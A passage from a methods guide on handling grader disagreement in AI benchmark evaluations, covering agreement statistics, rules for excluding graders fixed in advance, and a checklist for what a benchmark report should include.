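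A team should therefore calculate agreement before anyone reviews, corrects or removes scores. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for *KnowVis*, a benchmark of factual knowledge in AI-generated images. Three people rated each image from 1 to 5, and the researchers reviewed only the 12.81% of cases in which ratings were more than one point apart. They calculated an alpha of 0.72 from the initial ratings, so the review could not raise it.

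That alpha may still overstate how much the raters would agree independently. They couldn't see one another's scores, but they could all see the same output from a model grader, which may have made their ratings more similar.

#### Rules fixed in advance

Yu and colleagues also set their rules for reviewing and combining ratings before the formal ratings began. A team that sets its rules after seeing the results can, even unintentionally, choose the treatment that favours the model it prefers. If all five answers in the example came from one model, a rival that scored 3.50 would win with every grader kept or only E removed, and lose under the other two treatments.

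The rules should state how much a grader may disagree with the others, what evidence justifies removing a grader, how many times a grader can be retrained, how to correct scores for severity, and how far back to invalidate a grader's scores. Someone who can't see model names or results should decide cases the rules don't cover, and the team should record each decision and the reason for it.

### What to report

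Papers often omit information readers need to judge these decisions. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published at major language technology venues between 2018 and 2025. They extracted the details with Gemini 3.1 Pro, after finding that it agreed with carefully checked labels about as well as two people agreed with each other.

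Papers reported how they recruited annotators for 90.4% of tasks and the number of items annotated for 86.0%. They described training for 18.7% of tasks and released the guidelines for 34.1%. Papers that used people to evaluate models gave less detail about training and quality control than papers that used them to build datasets. The true reporting rates may be lower, because the researchers selected papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned annotation. Some teams may also have trained annotators or checked their work without reporting it.

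A benchmark report should include the following:

- The rules for flagging, correcting and removing graders, and whether the team set them before seeing the models' results.
- The number of graders flagged, retrained, corrected and removed, with the reasons.
- The number of scores discarded and regraded, and any answers left with fewer graders than planned.
- Agreement before any exclusions or corrections, on each rubric dimension.
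- Each model's results with all the original scores, after exclusions alone, and after both exclusions and corrections.

If the models rank in the same order under every treatment, readers can accept the ranking without agreeing with the team's choice of treatment. If the order changes, the report should describe the ranking as unresolved unless the blind review gives a strong reason to prefer one treatment. Including a result with the known careless scores lets readers see how much the team's decisions mattered, though it isn't a serious alternative to the corrected result.

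For model graders, the report should include the version, instructions and settings that the team recorded. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also recommend explaining the decision rules and how the team validated the scores.

Where privacy and contracts allow, the team should release the individual scores with anonymous grader labels and mark which scores it excluded or corrected. Other researchers can then apply a different rule or restore a grader they think the team was wrong to remove.
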